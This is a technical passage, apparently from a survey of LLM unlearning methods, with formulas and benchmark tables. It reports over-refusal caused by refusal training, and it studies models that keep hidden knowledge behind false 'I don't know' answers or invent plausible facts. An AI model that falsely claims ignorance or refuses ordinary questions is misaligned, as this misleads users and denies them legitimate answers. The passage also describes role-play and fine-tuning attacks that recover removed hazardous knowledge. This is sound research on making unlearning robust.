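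This rule would rank the retrained model below several damaged ones. The retrained model has a forgetting score of 0.31 and a utility of 0.99, which gives a harmonic mean of 0.47, compared with 0.69 for NPO's chosen trial and 0.87 for GradDiff's. The rule therefore favours training past the point where the model behaves like the retrained one. The final ranking also included privacy, which put GradDiff last, but the models had already been selected during tuning.

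Including fluency on forget prompts in utility reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A trial with no readable forget answers would have a utility of zero and be rejected. But a trial that kept all its knowledge and half its fluency would have a utility of 0.67. With a forgetting score of 0.97, its harmonic mean would be 0.79, higher than the 0.75 of a trial that kept all its knowledge and fluency but had a forgetting score of 0.60.

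The same effect appears in the NPO runs by Peleg and colleagues. Seven of these runs use Llama, four with different learning rates and three more with different retain weights. The table applies six possible rules to these seven runs. Forgetting is the share of facts the model does not reveal, and the harmonic means use MMLU and quality relative to the original model.

| Rule | Run chosen | Facts revealed (%) | Quality |
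|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest facts revealed | $2 \times 10^{-5}$, weight 1 | 4 | 9.4 |
| Fewest facts revealed, MMLU within 5 points of the original | $2 \times 10^{-5}$, weight 1 | 4 | 9.4 |
| Harmonic mean of forgetting and MMLU | $2 \times 10^{-5}$, weight 1 | 4 | 9.4 |
| Harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, with utility combining MMLU and quality | $8 \times 10^{-6}$, weight 3 | 12 | 41.5 |
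| Fewest facts revealed, quality at least 40 | $8 \times 10^{-6}$, weight 3 | 12 | 41.5 |
| Highest retain accuracy | $8 \times 10^{-6}$, weight 5 | 20 | 46.0 |

The first three rules select the run with the worst writing of the seven, and adding an MMLU requirement does not prevent this. Peleg and colleagues aimed for a quality of at least 40 and used the run at $8 \times 10^{-6}$ with weight 3. They did not apply this minimum strictly, since the PDU run they chose had a quality of 39.9.

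Small differences in the quality score mean little. The score is based on 100 comparisons, and if about 60% of them are ties, its sampling error is roughly three points. The judge was also inconsistent when Peleg and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, giving conflicting verdicts in 55.3% of pairs, excluding those it called a tie both times. They therefore counted a win only when the judge preferred the same answer in both orders.

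### Stopping rules that would catch broken text

The rule could not detect a fault in the NPO run that passed the quality check. When Peleg and colleagues used that run's settings to unlearn the four SUITE topics one after another, 25.3% of the answers to forget prompts were gibberish. To catch this, a stopping rule has to check the model's answers to forget prompts, preferably with wordings that training did not use.

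Setting a minimum standard for readability is safer than averaging readability with forgetting, because strong forgetting can make up for poor readability in an average. A developer could save a checkpoint every few updates, discard any that produces clearly more gibberish than the original model on either the material to be forgotten or everyday questions, and choose the one that forgets best from the rest. A method such as GradDiff might then have no acceptable checkpoint, which would be a reason to change the method or its settings. If there are repeated unlearning requests, the developer would need to run the check after each one.

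Dorna and colleagues also suggest stopping once the model's behaviour has returned to its "default" state. Without a retrained model, a developer could estimate that state from the model's loss on similar material it has never seen. This is possible for TOFU because Dorna and colleagues generated extra fictitious authors in the same way as the originals. A real event such as the Challenger disaster has no equally close substitute, so the readability check matters more there.

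The check needs few answers. The original Llama 3.2 wrote gibberish in 0.4% of its answers to SUITE's forget prompts, so a sample of 300 answers should contain about one that is gibberish. At a rate of 5%, 300 answers should contain about 15.

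## Training the model to give a fluent replacement answer

A stopping rule can discard a checkpoint that produces nonsense, but it doesn't train the model to give a better answer. Neither do gradient ascent and NPO, which only make the old answer less likely. Other methods train the model on a new answer to each forget prompt, which may be a refusal, an invented fact or a deliberately vague sentence.

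### Training on "I don't know"

The simplest approach, rejection tuning, replaces the answers in the forget set with "I don't know" and fine-tunes the model on the result. It can leave the knowledge almost untouched. *Unlearning That Lasts* reports a test on RWKU in which Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, had to forget ten well-known people. A fact counts as revealed if the model gives it in response to any of several rewordings of the question. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the original model revealed 91.0% of the facts and still revealed 89.1% after rejection tuning.

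Preference optimization also pushes the old answer down. IdkPO (listed as IdkDPO in the OpenUnlearning ranking) applies direct preference optimization with "I don't know" as the preferred answer and the old answer as the rejected one. Let $y_a$ be the new reply and $y_f$ the old answer, and let $r_a$ and $r_f$ be their current probabilities divided by their original ones. With the same factor of 2 as in NPO, the gradient is

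$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}\left[W\left(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_f \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_a \mid x)\right)\right], \qquad W = \frac{2r_f^{\beta}}{r_a^{\beta} + r_f^{\beta}}$$

The weight $W$ shrinks when the old answer becomes less likely, but also when the new reply becomes more likely. A model that has memorised an answer gives "I don't know" a tiny probability, which can easily grow a thousandfold. At $\beta = 1$, that growth alone would cut $W$ from 1 to 0.002, even if the old answer were as likely as before. At $\beta = 0.1$, $W$ would still be 0.67. This may be one reason models trained with preference optimization can forget too little. On LPF, a set of 100 questions in *Unlearning That Lasts* about five historical events, preference optimization reduced the share of accessible facts from 76% to 32%.

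Refusal training also tends to make the model refuse ordinary questions. Every forget question gets the same reply, and many retain questions look like forget questions, so the model can learn to refuse all questions of that type. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested IdkPO on TOFU with Llama 2. Utility, measured only on questions the model should still answer, fell from 0.62 to 0.52 after the model was trained to forget 1% of the authors, and to 0.59 after 10%. Needless refusals are a likely cause, but the score does not separate them from other errors.

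After unlearning with JensUn, the model needlessly refused about 4% of the time on neighbouring topics. It never refused 88.2% of the 400 questions tested, even though each was asked in ten wordings. None of its answers contained the exact words "No idea", which it was trained to give, so it had learned to refuse in general and not just to repeat the phrase.

IdkPO does not always produce readable refusals. When Llama 2 was trained to forget 10% of the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark, a language model judge found only 65% of its answers about them sensible and consistent with the question. Mekala and colleagues attribute this to the fixed reply, which differs so much from the model's original answers that training has to change the weights more drastically.

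### Plausible substitutes

Alternate preference optimization (AltPO), their remedy, keeps the preference loss but replaces "I don't know" with an answer that fits the question. They show the original model a forget question with its answer and ask it to write a plausible answer with different facts. For "The author was born in Kuwait", it might write "The author was born in Cairo". They note that a model that never saw the forget set would be a better writer, since it could not leak anything. The full loss adds ordinary training on the retain set:

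$$L_{\mathrm{AltPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{y_a}\left[L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_a, y_f \mid x_f)\right] - w_r \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x_r)$$

The gradient formula above may explain why a similar answer helps. Both sentences begin "The author was born in", so their gradients cancel on these words. The gradients first differ at the place name, where training lowers the probability of "Kuwait" and raises that of "Cairo". Gradient ascent and NPO also lower the probability of the shared grammar words.

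Mekala and colleagues sample several substitute answers for each question, which spreads the probability over them. Training on a single substitute would teach the model to give that one false answer with confidence.

The table shows their results for Llama 2 after unlearning 10% of the authors. For the last column, they ran the gibberish classifier on the answers and tested whether its scores followed the same distribution as its scores for the retrained model's answers. A value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the two sets of scores.

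| Model | Forget quality | Utility | Sensible answers to forget prompts | Match with the retrained model's classifier scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $2 \times 10^{-20}$ | 0.62 | 100% | 0.0002 |
| Retrained | 1.0 | 0.62 | 100% | 1.0 |
| GradDiff | 0.00004 | 0.64 | 1% | 0 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 20% | $10^{-13}$ |
| IdkPO | 0.37 | 0.59 | 65% | 0 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 86% | 0.92 |

NPO and AltPO score almost the same on forget quality and utility, although the judge rejected four out of five of NPO's answers. The last column measures resemblance, not fluency. The original model fails that test even though all its answers are sensible, and a model that always refused politely could fail it too. AltPO still gave a nonsensical or inconsistent answer to about one forget prompt in seven.

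### Vague answers from a language model

ReLearn, the method of Xu and colleagues, uses only ordinary training and does not train the model against the old answer. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, prepares the data, first rewriting each forget question in four ways so that forgetting does not depend on one wording.

| Variant | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The phrasing | "Can you tell me Isabella Marquez's email address?" |
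| Contextual | The situation | "What is Isabella Marquez's email address for her professional account at XYZ Corporation?" |
| Noise | The spelling | "WhaT iz Isabella Marquez's email addres?" |
| Logical | What the question asks for | "What contact information does Isabella Marquez have that includes her email address?" |

The same model then writes a vague answer to each variant. The answer must stay relevant to the question without including the original sensitive content or adding new sensitive content. A language model reasons through each answer against a list of safety criteria, and any answer that fails is rewritten.

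Xu and colleagues also split the new answers into sentence beginnings and endings, so that the model does not learn to be vague only when it sees a question. They mix these data in equal parts with general questions and chatbot instructions. With $\tilde D_F$ the new forget data, $D_G$ the general data, $D_R$ the retain set and $\theta_0$ the original weights, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde D_F \cup D_G}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{D_R}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{D_R}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta_0}\right)\right]$$

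The first two terms are cross-entropy on the new answers and on the retain answers, and the third is KL divergence on the retain set.

The forgetting rate is the share of answers to forget questions that contain fewer than 30% of the key names and details in the reference answer, or that contradict it. The retention rate is the share of answers to retain questions that contain more than 30% of the key names and details in the reference answer and do not contradict it. GradDiff and NPO here include ordinary retain training.

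| Model | KnowUnDo, Llama 2: forgetting | Retention | TOFU, Llama 2: forgetting | Retention | KnowUnDo, Gemma 2: forgetting | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| GradDiff | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| NPO | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| ReLearn | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.66 |

ReLearn forgot less of the target knowledge than the other methods but retained far more of the rest, and human raters found its answers almost perfectly fluent. An answer that only repeats "at" counts as perfect forgetting under these definitions, so the other methods' near-perfect forgetting rates partly reflect broken text. Retention was 0.98 on TOFU and 0.74 on KnowUnDo, probably because TOFU's figure comes from questions in the training data and KnowUnDo's from held-out questions.

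The retention rate also allows some invented details. When asked what other awards the fictitious writer Marco Rossi had been nominated for, the ReLearn model named the right prize but said the nomination was for a blend of historical and psychological horror. The original model credited Rossi's portrayal of historical Italian settings.

Vague answers can reveal more than they seem to. One replacement answer about Marquez refers to "an electronic messaging system using a standard address format associated with her name". Her real address is her first and last names at a Spanish mail domain, so the checking step accepted an answer that hints at half of the address.

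ReLearn lowers the probability of the old answer only by training the model on a different one. For example, the old answer begins "Isabella Marquez can be contacted via email at", while the new one says she "can be reached through" something. The new data contain no examples that start with the old wording and then give a different answer. In a role-play attack, however, ReLearn's forgetting rate rose by 6.9%, while the rates for gradient ascent and NPO fell by 5.0% and 9.1%.

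Training on fluent answers can also repair a model damaged by unlearning. Xu and colleagues ran ReLearn on a model already unlearned with NPO, which improved its retention and writing without weakening the forgetting. Its retention stayed below that of a model trained only with ReLearn, so some of the damage remained.

### JensUn and its bounded loss

JensUn uses a two-word refusal and changes the way training measures the distance to it. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = \frac{1}{2}(P + Q)$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

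$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69, because $M$ is the average of the two distributions. Wherever $P$ has some probability, $M$ has at least half as much, so the ratio inside the logarithm never exceeds 2. KL divergence has no upper limit.

When the target gives all its probability to one token and the model gives that token probability $q$, the divergence simplifies to

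$$\mathrm{JSD} = \log 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[q\log q - (1+q)\log(1+q)\right]$$

*Unlearning That Lasts* derives the total size of the gradient of its Jensen-Shannon loss with respect to the logits. It is $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives the target token. For KL divergence to the same target, which equals the usual cross-entropy, the size is $2(1-q)$.

| Probability of the target token | KL loss | KL gradient | Jensen-Shannon loss | Jensen-Shannon gradient |
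|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 2.00 | 0.693 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 1.98 | 0.665 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.80 | 0.526 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.216 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.036 | 0.07 |

At the start of unlearning, the model considers the refusal very unlikely, so KL divergence pushes with nearly full force. The retain loss compares the model with its original self and starts at zero, so nothing opposes the push. Under the Jensen-Shannon divergence both gradients start near zero and grow together. (AdamW's rescaling probably helps training leave the flat region at the top of the table.)

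A test on LPF with Llama 3.2 used the same kind of target for the forget answers under both losses. In the last column, 0.5 means that a judge rated the model's everyday answers as good as the original model's.

| Method | Facts revealed (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76 | 60.1 | 0.50 |
| Direct preference optimization | 32 | 54.3 | 0.42 |
| KL divergence | 1 | 51.3 | 0.36 |
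| JensUn | 0 | 56.0 | 0.48 |

The choice of phrase mattered less. With "Don't know that" as the target, JensUn again removed all the facts, with a quality of 0.44.

JensUn's weakness is how its refusals end. For each forget question, it repeats "No idea" and cuts the result to the length of the old answer, so a four-token answer becomes "No idea No idea" and a one-token answer becomes "No". Neither target ends properly, which would explain why so many of its answers were gibberish on SUITE, where the correct answers are one to four words long. Peleg and colleagues asked a JensUn model about a pop star's widely reported crisis in 2007. It began "No doubt's lead singer, Gwen Stefani" and then repeated itself. No Doubt is a band, so the model had produced the first word of its refusal and continued with something common in ordinary text.

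### A complete refusal in the model's own words

JensUn++ keeps the Jensen-Shannon divergence but trains the model towards a whole sentence. Peleg and colleagues asked each original model questions it could not answer, such as what currency the invented country Thalvoria uses, and took its usual reply with "Unfortunately," added in front as the target. On the Challenger topic, Llama 3.2 revealed 8% of the facts without the extra word and none with it. After further fine-tuning, the figures rose to 48% and 16%. Using "Sorry," or "Actually," instead also removed every fact but lowered accuracy on retain questions more than "Unfortunately," did.

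A refusal at the start of the answer offers no protection if the model somehow begins the old answer. Prefix mixing therefore trains the model to refuse partway through. For each example it picks a number $i$ of tokens from the old answer, places them before the refusal, and trains on the combined sequence. The probability of each choice is

$$\pi(0) = 0.5, \qquad \pi(i) = 0.5\cdot\frac{1/i}{\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} 1/k} \quad \text{for } i \geq 1$$

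Suppose the question is how long after liftoff Challenger broke apart, the old answer is "73 seconds", and each word counts as one token. Training then starts with the refusal half the time, inserts "73" first a third of the time, and inserts "73 seconds" first a sixth of the time. In the last case the model learns the following predictions:

| Answer so far | Token to predict next |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | Unfortunately, |
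| 73 | Unfortunately, |
| 73 seconds | Unfortunately, |
| 73 seconds Unfortunately, | I |
| 73 seconds Unfortunately, I | am |

The remaining rows train the model to complete the refusal "unable to verify this information." The text contains "73 seconds", but no row trains the model to write it. Without prefix mixing, the model learned the refusal for the training questions almost perfectly, with a training loss below one millionth, but it still gave 48% of the Challenger facts under some wording of the question.

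The loss also gives the first position half the total weight and divides the rest equally among the later positions. In the ten-token sequence above, each of the nine later positions gets a weight of about 0.06. The first prediction is always "Unfortunately,", whatever the prefix, so the loss mostly trains the model to refuse immediately. The same weights apply to retain answers.

Loss balancing controls the relative strength of the two goals. Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the forget and retain losses with respect to the logits. The total loss is

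$$L = \lambda_f\,\alpha\,L_f + \lambda_r L_r, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_f\| + \epsilon}$$

With $\lambda_f = 0.33$ and $\lambda_r = 1$, scaling makes the forget gradient at the logits about a third as long as the retain gradient. If $g_f$ has length 0.8 and $g_r$ has length 0.02, the scaling factor $\alpha$ is 0.025 and the forget gradient shrinks to 0.0066. The scaling applies only when both losses exceed a tiny threshold, because otherwise a retain loss of zero at the start would switch forgetting off. Without balancing, Peleg and colleagues needed a learning rate 13 times as high to remove the facts, and 44% of the facts returned after further fine-tuning, compared with 16% with balancing.

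These changes removed almost all the gibberish, but JensUn++ still refused too often. Training on the full SUITE data instead of the narrow data raised its accuracy on questions about the shuttle itself from 0% to 36%, still below the original model's 44%. The retain-set prompts used in training also sometimes include earlier forget questions and their refusals, so that the model learns to answer the next question normally after a refusal.

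### Invented facts, false ignorance and hidden knowledge

Gu and colleagues argue that replacement answers can be dishonest. They call a model dishonest if it makes up an explanation in place of forgotten content, or if it refuses and then drops the refusal when asked again. They think a plausible substitute misleads users more than openly admitting uncertainty does. They add that substitution relies on names and similar details, so it is hard to extend to a broad field such as hazardous biology.

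Mekala and colleagues had already defended invented answers in 2024 on the grounds that the retrained model also makes things up. They argue that a model should at least invent something coherent when asked about a name it wasn't trained on. They also suggest that a decoding method could filter out low-certainty answers, which is easier after training on several substitutes. But readers don't see the probabilities, so if a model gives five birthplaces a 20% chance each, whichever one it picks will look like a fact.

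A refusal can also be false. Gu and colleagues tested a method that trains a model to say "I don't know" about hazardous biology. The model often refused written questions but kept a high score on multiple-choice questions about the same material, so "No idea" would be a false answer from such a model. Two of the refusals in JensUn++, "I can't assist with that" and "I cannot answer this question", avoid this problem because they make no claim about what the model knows.

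Gu and colleagues tested whether refusals last by asking each question again after the model had refused it. A model unlearned with RMU almost never refused, so they briefly trained it to answer "I don't know". It then refused 63.4% of the questions the first time but only 26.2% both times.

Their alternative, ReVa, works on activations. From 20 prompts that the RMU model had refused, they extracted the direction $r$ of its activations in that state. They then trained the activations of forget text towards it, with the same kind of loss as RMU but with $r$ in place of the random vector:

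$$L_{\mathrm{ReVa}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_F}\left\|h_\theta(x) - c\,r\right\|^2$$

This model refused 60.9% of the questions when first asked and 45.4% both times it was asked. Applied after BLUR, another method that scrambles activations, ReVa reached 64.3% and 63.0%. Training took about 6 minutes, compared with 211 minutes for the "I don't know" method. ReVa did not help with multiple-choice questions, where the model chose an added "I don't know" option only 7.2% of the time.

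Stable refusals still do not prove that the knowledge is gone. ReVa keeps any knowledge that RMU failed to remove, and McKinney and colleagues recovered an RMU model's hazardous knowledge by training it on Wikipedia text. *Unlearning That Lasts* addresses this concern with similar tests on LPF, in which researchers trained unlearned models on the retain set and checked whether the forgotten facts returned. After 200 steps of unlearning, 23% of the facts came back in the JensUn model and 51% in the KL version. After 400 steps, 3% came back in the JensUn model and still 51% in the KL version.

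In a harder test, they trained an unlearned JensUn model on the forget questions for two of the five events and tested it on the other three. It recovered 5% of the facts about those three events after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. Storing the 400-step model's weights in 8 or 4 bits recovered none. JensUn therefore seems to do more than hide the answers, at least in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and for a hundred obscure facts. The drop from 23% to 3% shows that a model can refuse every question well before the knowledge becomes hard to recover.

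## Removing facts while keeping the grammar

Refusal and substitute-answer training need a new reply for every forget prompt, but another group of methods does not. Most of these methods change the original model's next-token probabilities where a token reveals an unwanted fact, then train the model to match the changed probabilities. In "The author was born in Kuwait", "Kuwait" should become less likely, while "was", "born" and "in" should stay as likely as before.

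### Predicting like a novice

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, uses the same contrast between novices and experts as CUT, the predecessor of RMU. CUT compared activations, whereas ELM compares next-token probabilities. The original model processes each forget text alone, after a prefix that attributes it to an expert ($c_-$), and after a prefix that attributes it to a novice ($c_+$). The target for the next token $w$ is

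$$p_{\text{target}}(w \mid x_{<t}) \propto p_{\text{orig}}(w \mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{p_{\text{orig}}(w \mid c_+, x_{<t})}{p_{\text{orig}}(w \mid c_-, x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

By Bayes' rule, the ratio measures how much each word shifts the model's estimate of whether a novice or an expert wrote the text. A technical term is more likely after the expert prefix, so its probability falls. A word such as "of" should have a ratio near 1, so its probability should barely change.

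The full loss has three terms:

$$L = \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\mathrm{CE}(p_\theta, p_{\text{target}})\right] + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{D_R}\left[\mathrm{CE}(p_\theta, p_{\text{orig}})\right] + \lambda_3 L_{\text{fluency}}$$

CE is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the distribution it should match. The first term trains the model towards the novice-like target, and the second keeps its predictions on retain text close to the original model's. Training changes only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to a few early layers.

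Gandikota and colleagues set $\eta$ to 500, so a word that is just 1% more likely after the novice prefix is weighted up by a factor of about 145. The target can therefore favour an odd word over a fluent one, which may explain why smaller models also need the fluency term. To build the training text for this term, the researchers add to each forget prompt a sentence that calls the concept harmful and proposes another topic. They then generate a continuation from the reweighted probabilities and train the model on the new tokens. For smaller models, ELM thus prescribes a change of subject, but not the words that follow.

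When asked how a difference between two virus families affects vaccine development, the ELM version of Zephyr wrote "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant. But again, vaccine development is very crucial." The answer is grammatical but contains almost no information. Another reply went from discussing a viral protein to computer viruses and video games.

Gandikota and colleagues scored fluency by prompting each model with WMDP questions, letting it write up to 500 tokens, and measuring the perplexity of the text under a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table also gives accuracy on hazardous biology questions, where guessing would give 25%.

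| Model | Biology accuracy: original | RMU | ELM | Perplexity: original | RMU | ELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 64.4 | 30.5 | 29.7 | 6.0 | 24.8 | 10.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.6 | 33.5 | 28.7 | 10.5 | 29.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.2 | 49.4 | 33.3 | 9.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 71.3 | 46.2 | 32.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 7.4 |

ELM had much lower perplexity than RMU on Zephyr and Mistral, but slightly higher perplexity on Llama 3 8B and more than twice as high on the Instruct version. RMU's low perplexity on the two Llama models is doubtful evidence of fluency, because repetitive text also has low perplexity. RMU also cut Llama 3 8B's MMLU accuracy from 62.1% to 40.1%, so it is unlikely to have improved the model's writing.

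An ablation on Zephyr shows the same weakness in perplexity as a measure. Gandikota and colleagues replaced ELM's target with random values and its fluency text with Wikipedia text. The resulting model kept repeating the word "crefactor", yet its perplexity was 9.5, better than full ELM's 11.0. Removing only the fluency term raised perplexity to 29.8 and produced gibberish. Two larger models, Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3 70B, scored about the same with or without that term. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that larger models identify more precisely which text belongs to the concept.

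### Lowering the target token's score

UNDIAL also trains towards a fixed distribution, the original model's predictions with the correct token's logit lowered by $\beta$. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *UNDIAL*, call this self-distillation, because the targets come from the original model itself. With $p_{\text{adj}}$ for the adjusted probabilities, they minimise

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{CE}\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t}),\, p_{\text{adj}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\right)\right]$$

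This loss is lowest when the model matches the target, so continued training does not keep lowering the token's probability the way gradient ascent does. If the original model had a good second choice, the unlearned model usually predicts that word instead.

Dong and colleagues tested UNDIAL on GPT-Neo 125M, a small model that had memorised passages of its training data. The table shows how much memorised text each model still reproduced, along with three measures of its continuations of Wikipedia passages. MAUVE measures how closely machine text resembles human text, and higher is better. The strength settings cannot be compared between methods.

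| Method | Strength | Memorised text reproduced | MAUVE | Perplexity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.202 | 0.718 | 17.2 | 0.035 |
| Gradient ascent | 3 | 0.092 | 0.119 | 10.5 | 0.163 |
| Gradient ascent | 5 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 3.4 | 0.990 |
| NPO | 1 | 0.114 | 0.685 | 26.5 | 0.077 |
| NPO | 2 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 17.7 | 0.138 |
| UNDIAL | 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 | 32.6 | 0.010 |
| UNDIAL | 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 | 65.6 | 0.005 |
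| UNDIAL | 30 | 0.013 | 0.437 | 64.6 | 0.005 |

UNDIAL caused no looping at any strength, and its MAUVE score levelled off, while those of gradient ascent and NPO collapsed. Its perplexity still rose almost fourfold at the higher strengths, so ordinary prose got worse. Average accuracy on six question-answering tests fell only slightly, from 0.503 to between 0.498 and 0.500.

These results look much better than UNDIAL's results in later comparisons, where it left most Challenger facts accessible. The difference in task probably matters, because changing one word can stop a model from reciting a passage, but the model can still state a fact in many other wordings.

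### Choosing the tokens

UNDIAL lowers the scores of grammatical words like "of" as well as names. Dong and colleagues therefore tried a version called FUNDIAL, which applies the loss only to nouns and named entities identified by a language parser. It preserved the model's writing better for the same amount of forgetting.

Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, sort the words of each forget answer into unwanted words and general words. They use one of two tools:

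- ChatGPT reads the answer and marks the unwanted words directly.
- DistilBERT, a small model that fills in blanks, tries to guess each word from the rest of the text. If it guesses correctly, the word counts as general.

The second tool suits long texts, such as the samples in the Harry Potter part of MUSE. Each has about 175,000 words, too many for ChatGPT to process at once.

On TOFU, with 5% of the authors to be forgotten, NPO lowered utility from 0.76 to 0.11. When Zhou and colleagues applied NPO only to the unwanted words, utility still fell by 74%, and the model's loss on the general words rose even though no term in the objective targeted them.

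They therefore changed the loss in two ways. The new forget term acts on the unwanted tokens' logits instead of their probabilities. With $\bar z$ the average logit of those tokens, it is

$$L_{\text{LPL}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta(\bar z_{\text{ref}} - \bar z_\theta)\right)\right]$$

Like NPO's loss, this loss approaches zero as forgetting proceeds. However, raising unrelated tokens' scores can lower NPO's loss but not this one. The second change is ordinary training on the general words in the forget answers.

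Zhou and colleagues report that their method balances forget quality and utility better than NPO, but neither score measures how readable the answers are. In Zhai and colleagues' TOFU comparison, the method's fluency score was 0.79 on Llama 2, slightly below NPO's 0.81, and both methods scored about 0.86 on Llama 3.1.

*Learning What to Forget* (2026) selects tokens to unlearn without using a parser or a second language model. It treats a token as specific to the forget set if the model can unlearn it without doing worse on the retain set. A small scorer multiplies each token's activation by a learned weight vector and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training alternates between the scorer and the model, and extra loss terms push the scores towards 0 or 1 and keep the share of selected tokens near a preset budget.

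On TOFU, the scorer ranked a factual token above a structural one about 75% of the time, compared with 67% to 68% for the best earlier rules and 50% for chance. The paper then combined different token choices with different losses on Llama 3.2 1B. The paper's quality score is the percentage drop in knowledge of the forget set minus the percentage drop on the retain set.

| Token choice | Forget loss | Quality score |
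|---|---|---|
| None | Saturated | 41.5 |
| Correct labels | Gradient ascent | 39.5 |
| Correct labels | Saturated | 86.2 |
| Learned scores | Saturated, adjusted by the scores | 78.1 |

Gradient ascent with perfect token labels did worse than a saturated loss with no token selection. The saturated loss on a token with probability $p$ is $p^{\beta}\log p$, which has its minimum at $p = e^{-1/\beta}$, so training stops lowering the token's probability at that point. The paper's other checks, of repetition and of answer quality against the original model, cover general writing, not answers to forget prompts.

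### One sentence under three losses

This example uses the sentence "The author was born in Kuwait" and assumes that, at each position, the model assigns probability to only the correct word and one rival. The starting probabilities below are invented. Gradient ascent uses the update rule and step size of 2 from the three-token example. The selective loss applies the saturated loss with $\beta = 0.5$ to "Kuwait" and a KL term that preserves the original predictions to the other words.

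| Word | Before | Gradient ascent, 8 updates | UNDIAL target, $\beta = 3$ | Selective loss, after settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.90 | 0.00000007 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| author | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| was | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| born | 0.90 | 0.00000007 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| in | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Kuwait | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

Gradient ascent destroys the model's predictions of "The" and "born" before its prediction of "Kuwait", because it pushes hardest on the words to which the model gave the lowest probability. The model can then no longer begin the sentence. UNDIAL does limited damage, but a rival word still becomes more likely than the correct one at four of the six positions. The selective loss changes only the place, so if the rival to "Kuwait" is "Cairo", the model writes "The author was born in Cairo".

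The example gives each position its own logits. In a real network the positions share weights, so Zhou and colleagues also needed to train on the general words.

### Smoothing attention

A method can also separate facts from grammar without labelling any tokens. At each layer, a language model combines information from earlier tokens in proportions called attention weights. A softmax produces these weights from scores, and dividing the scores by a temperature $\tau$ above 1 makes the weights more even:

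$$\mathrm{Attention} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\tau\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$ and $K$ determine the scores, $V$ holds the information to combine, and $d_k$ is a fixed scaling number. Three earlier tokens with scores of 4, 2 and 0 get weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at $\tau = 1$, and 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11 at $\tau = 2.3$.

*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the original model with smoothed attention as a teacher. It trains the model to match the teacher's predictions on the forget set, and adds a retain loss to preserve its other behaviour.

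The method works only if smoothing makes factual tokens much less likely while leaving function words, such as "is" and "the", fairly likely. To check this, the researchers had GPT-4o label the factual tokens and function words in TOFU answers, then measured the teacher's loss on each. As $\tau$ rose, the loss increased far more sharply for factual tokens than for function words. This is plausibly because predicting a name depends on looking back at the right words in the question, whereas grammar depends on patterns found throughout the training data. Smoothing only layers 6 to 8 had nearly the same effect.

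If the temperature is very high, each position receives a plain average of everything before it, and the teacher writes incoherently. On the TOFU task of forgetting 5% of the authors, results were stable at temperatures between 2.0 and 2.8.

With 10% of the authors to forget and ordinary retain training, attention smoothing scored 73.8 for utility and 78.7 for forgetting. NPO scored 56.6 for utility and 73.0 for forgetting, and GradDiff scored 50.3 and 0.01. Both scores include a measure of token variety, which probably explains GradDiff's near-zero forgetting score, since loops have little variety, but word salad would pass that check. Zare Zade and colleagues describe their model's answers to forget prompts as coherent text without the forgotten facts. Combining attention smoothing with refusal training raised the forgetting score to 86.9.

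When the researchers used smoothing to remove knowledge of real people, accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K fell from 75.5% to 68.8% with a KL retain term and to 63.9% with ordinary retain training.

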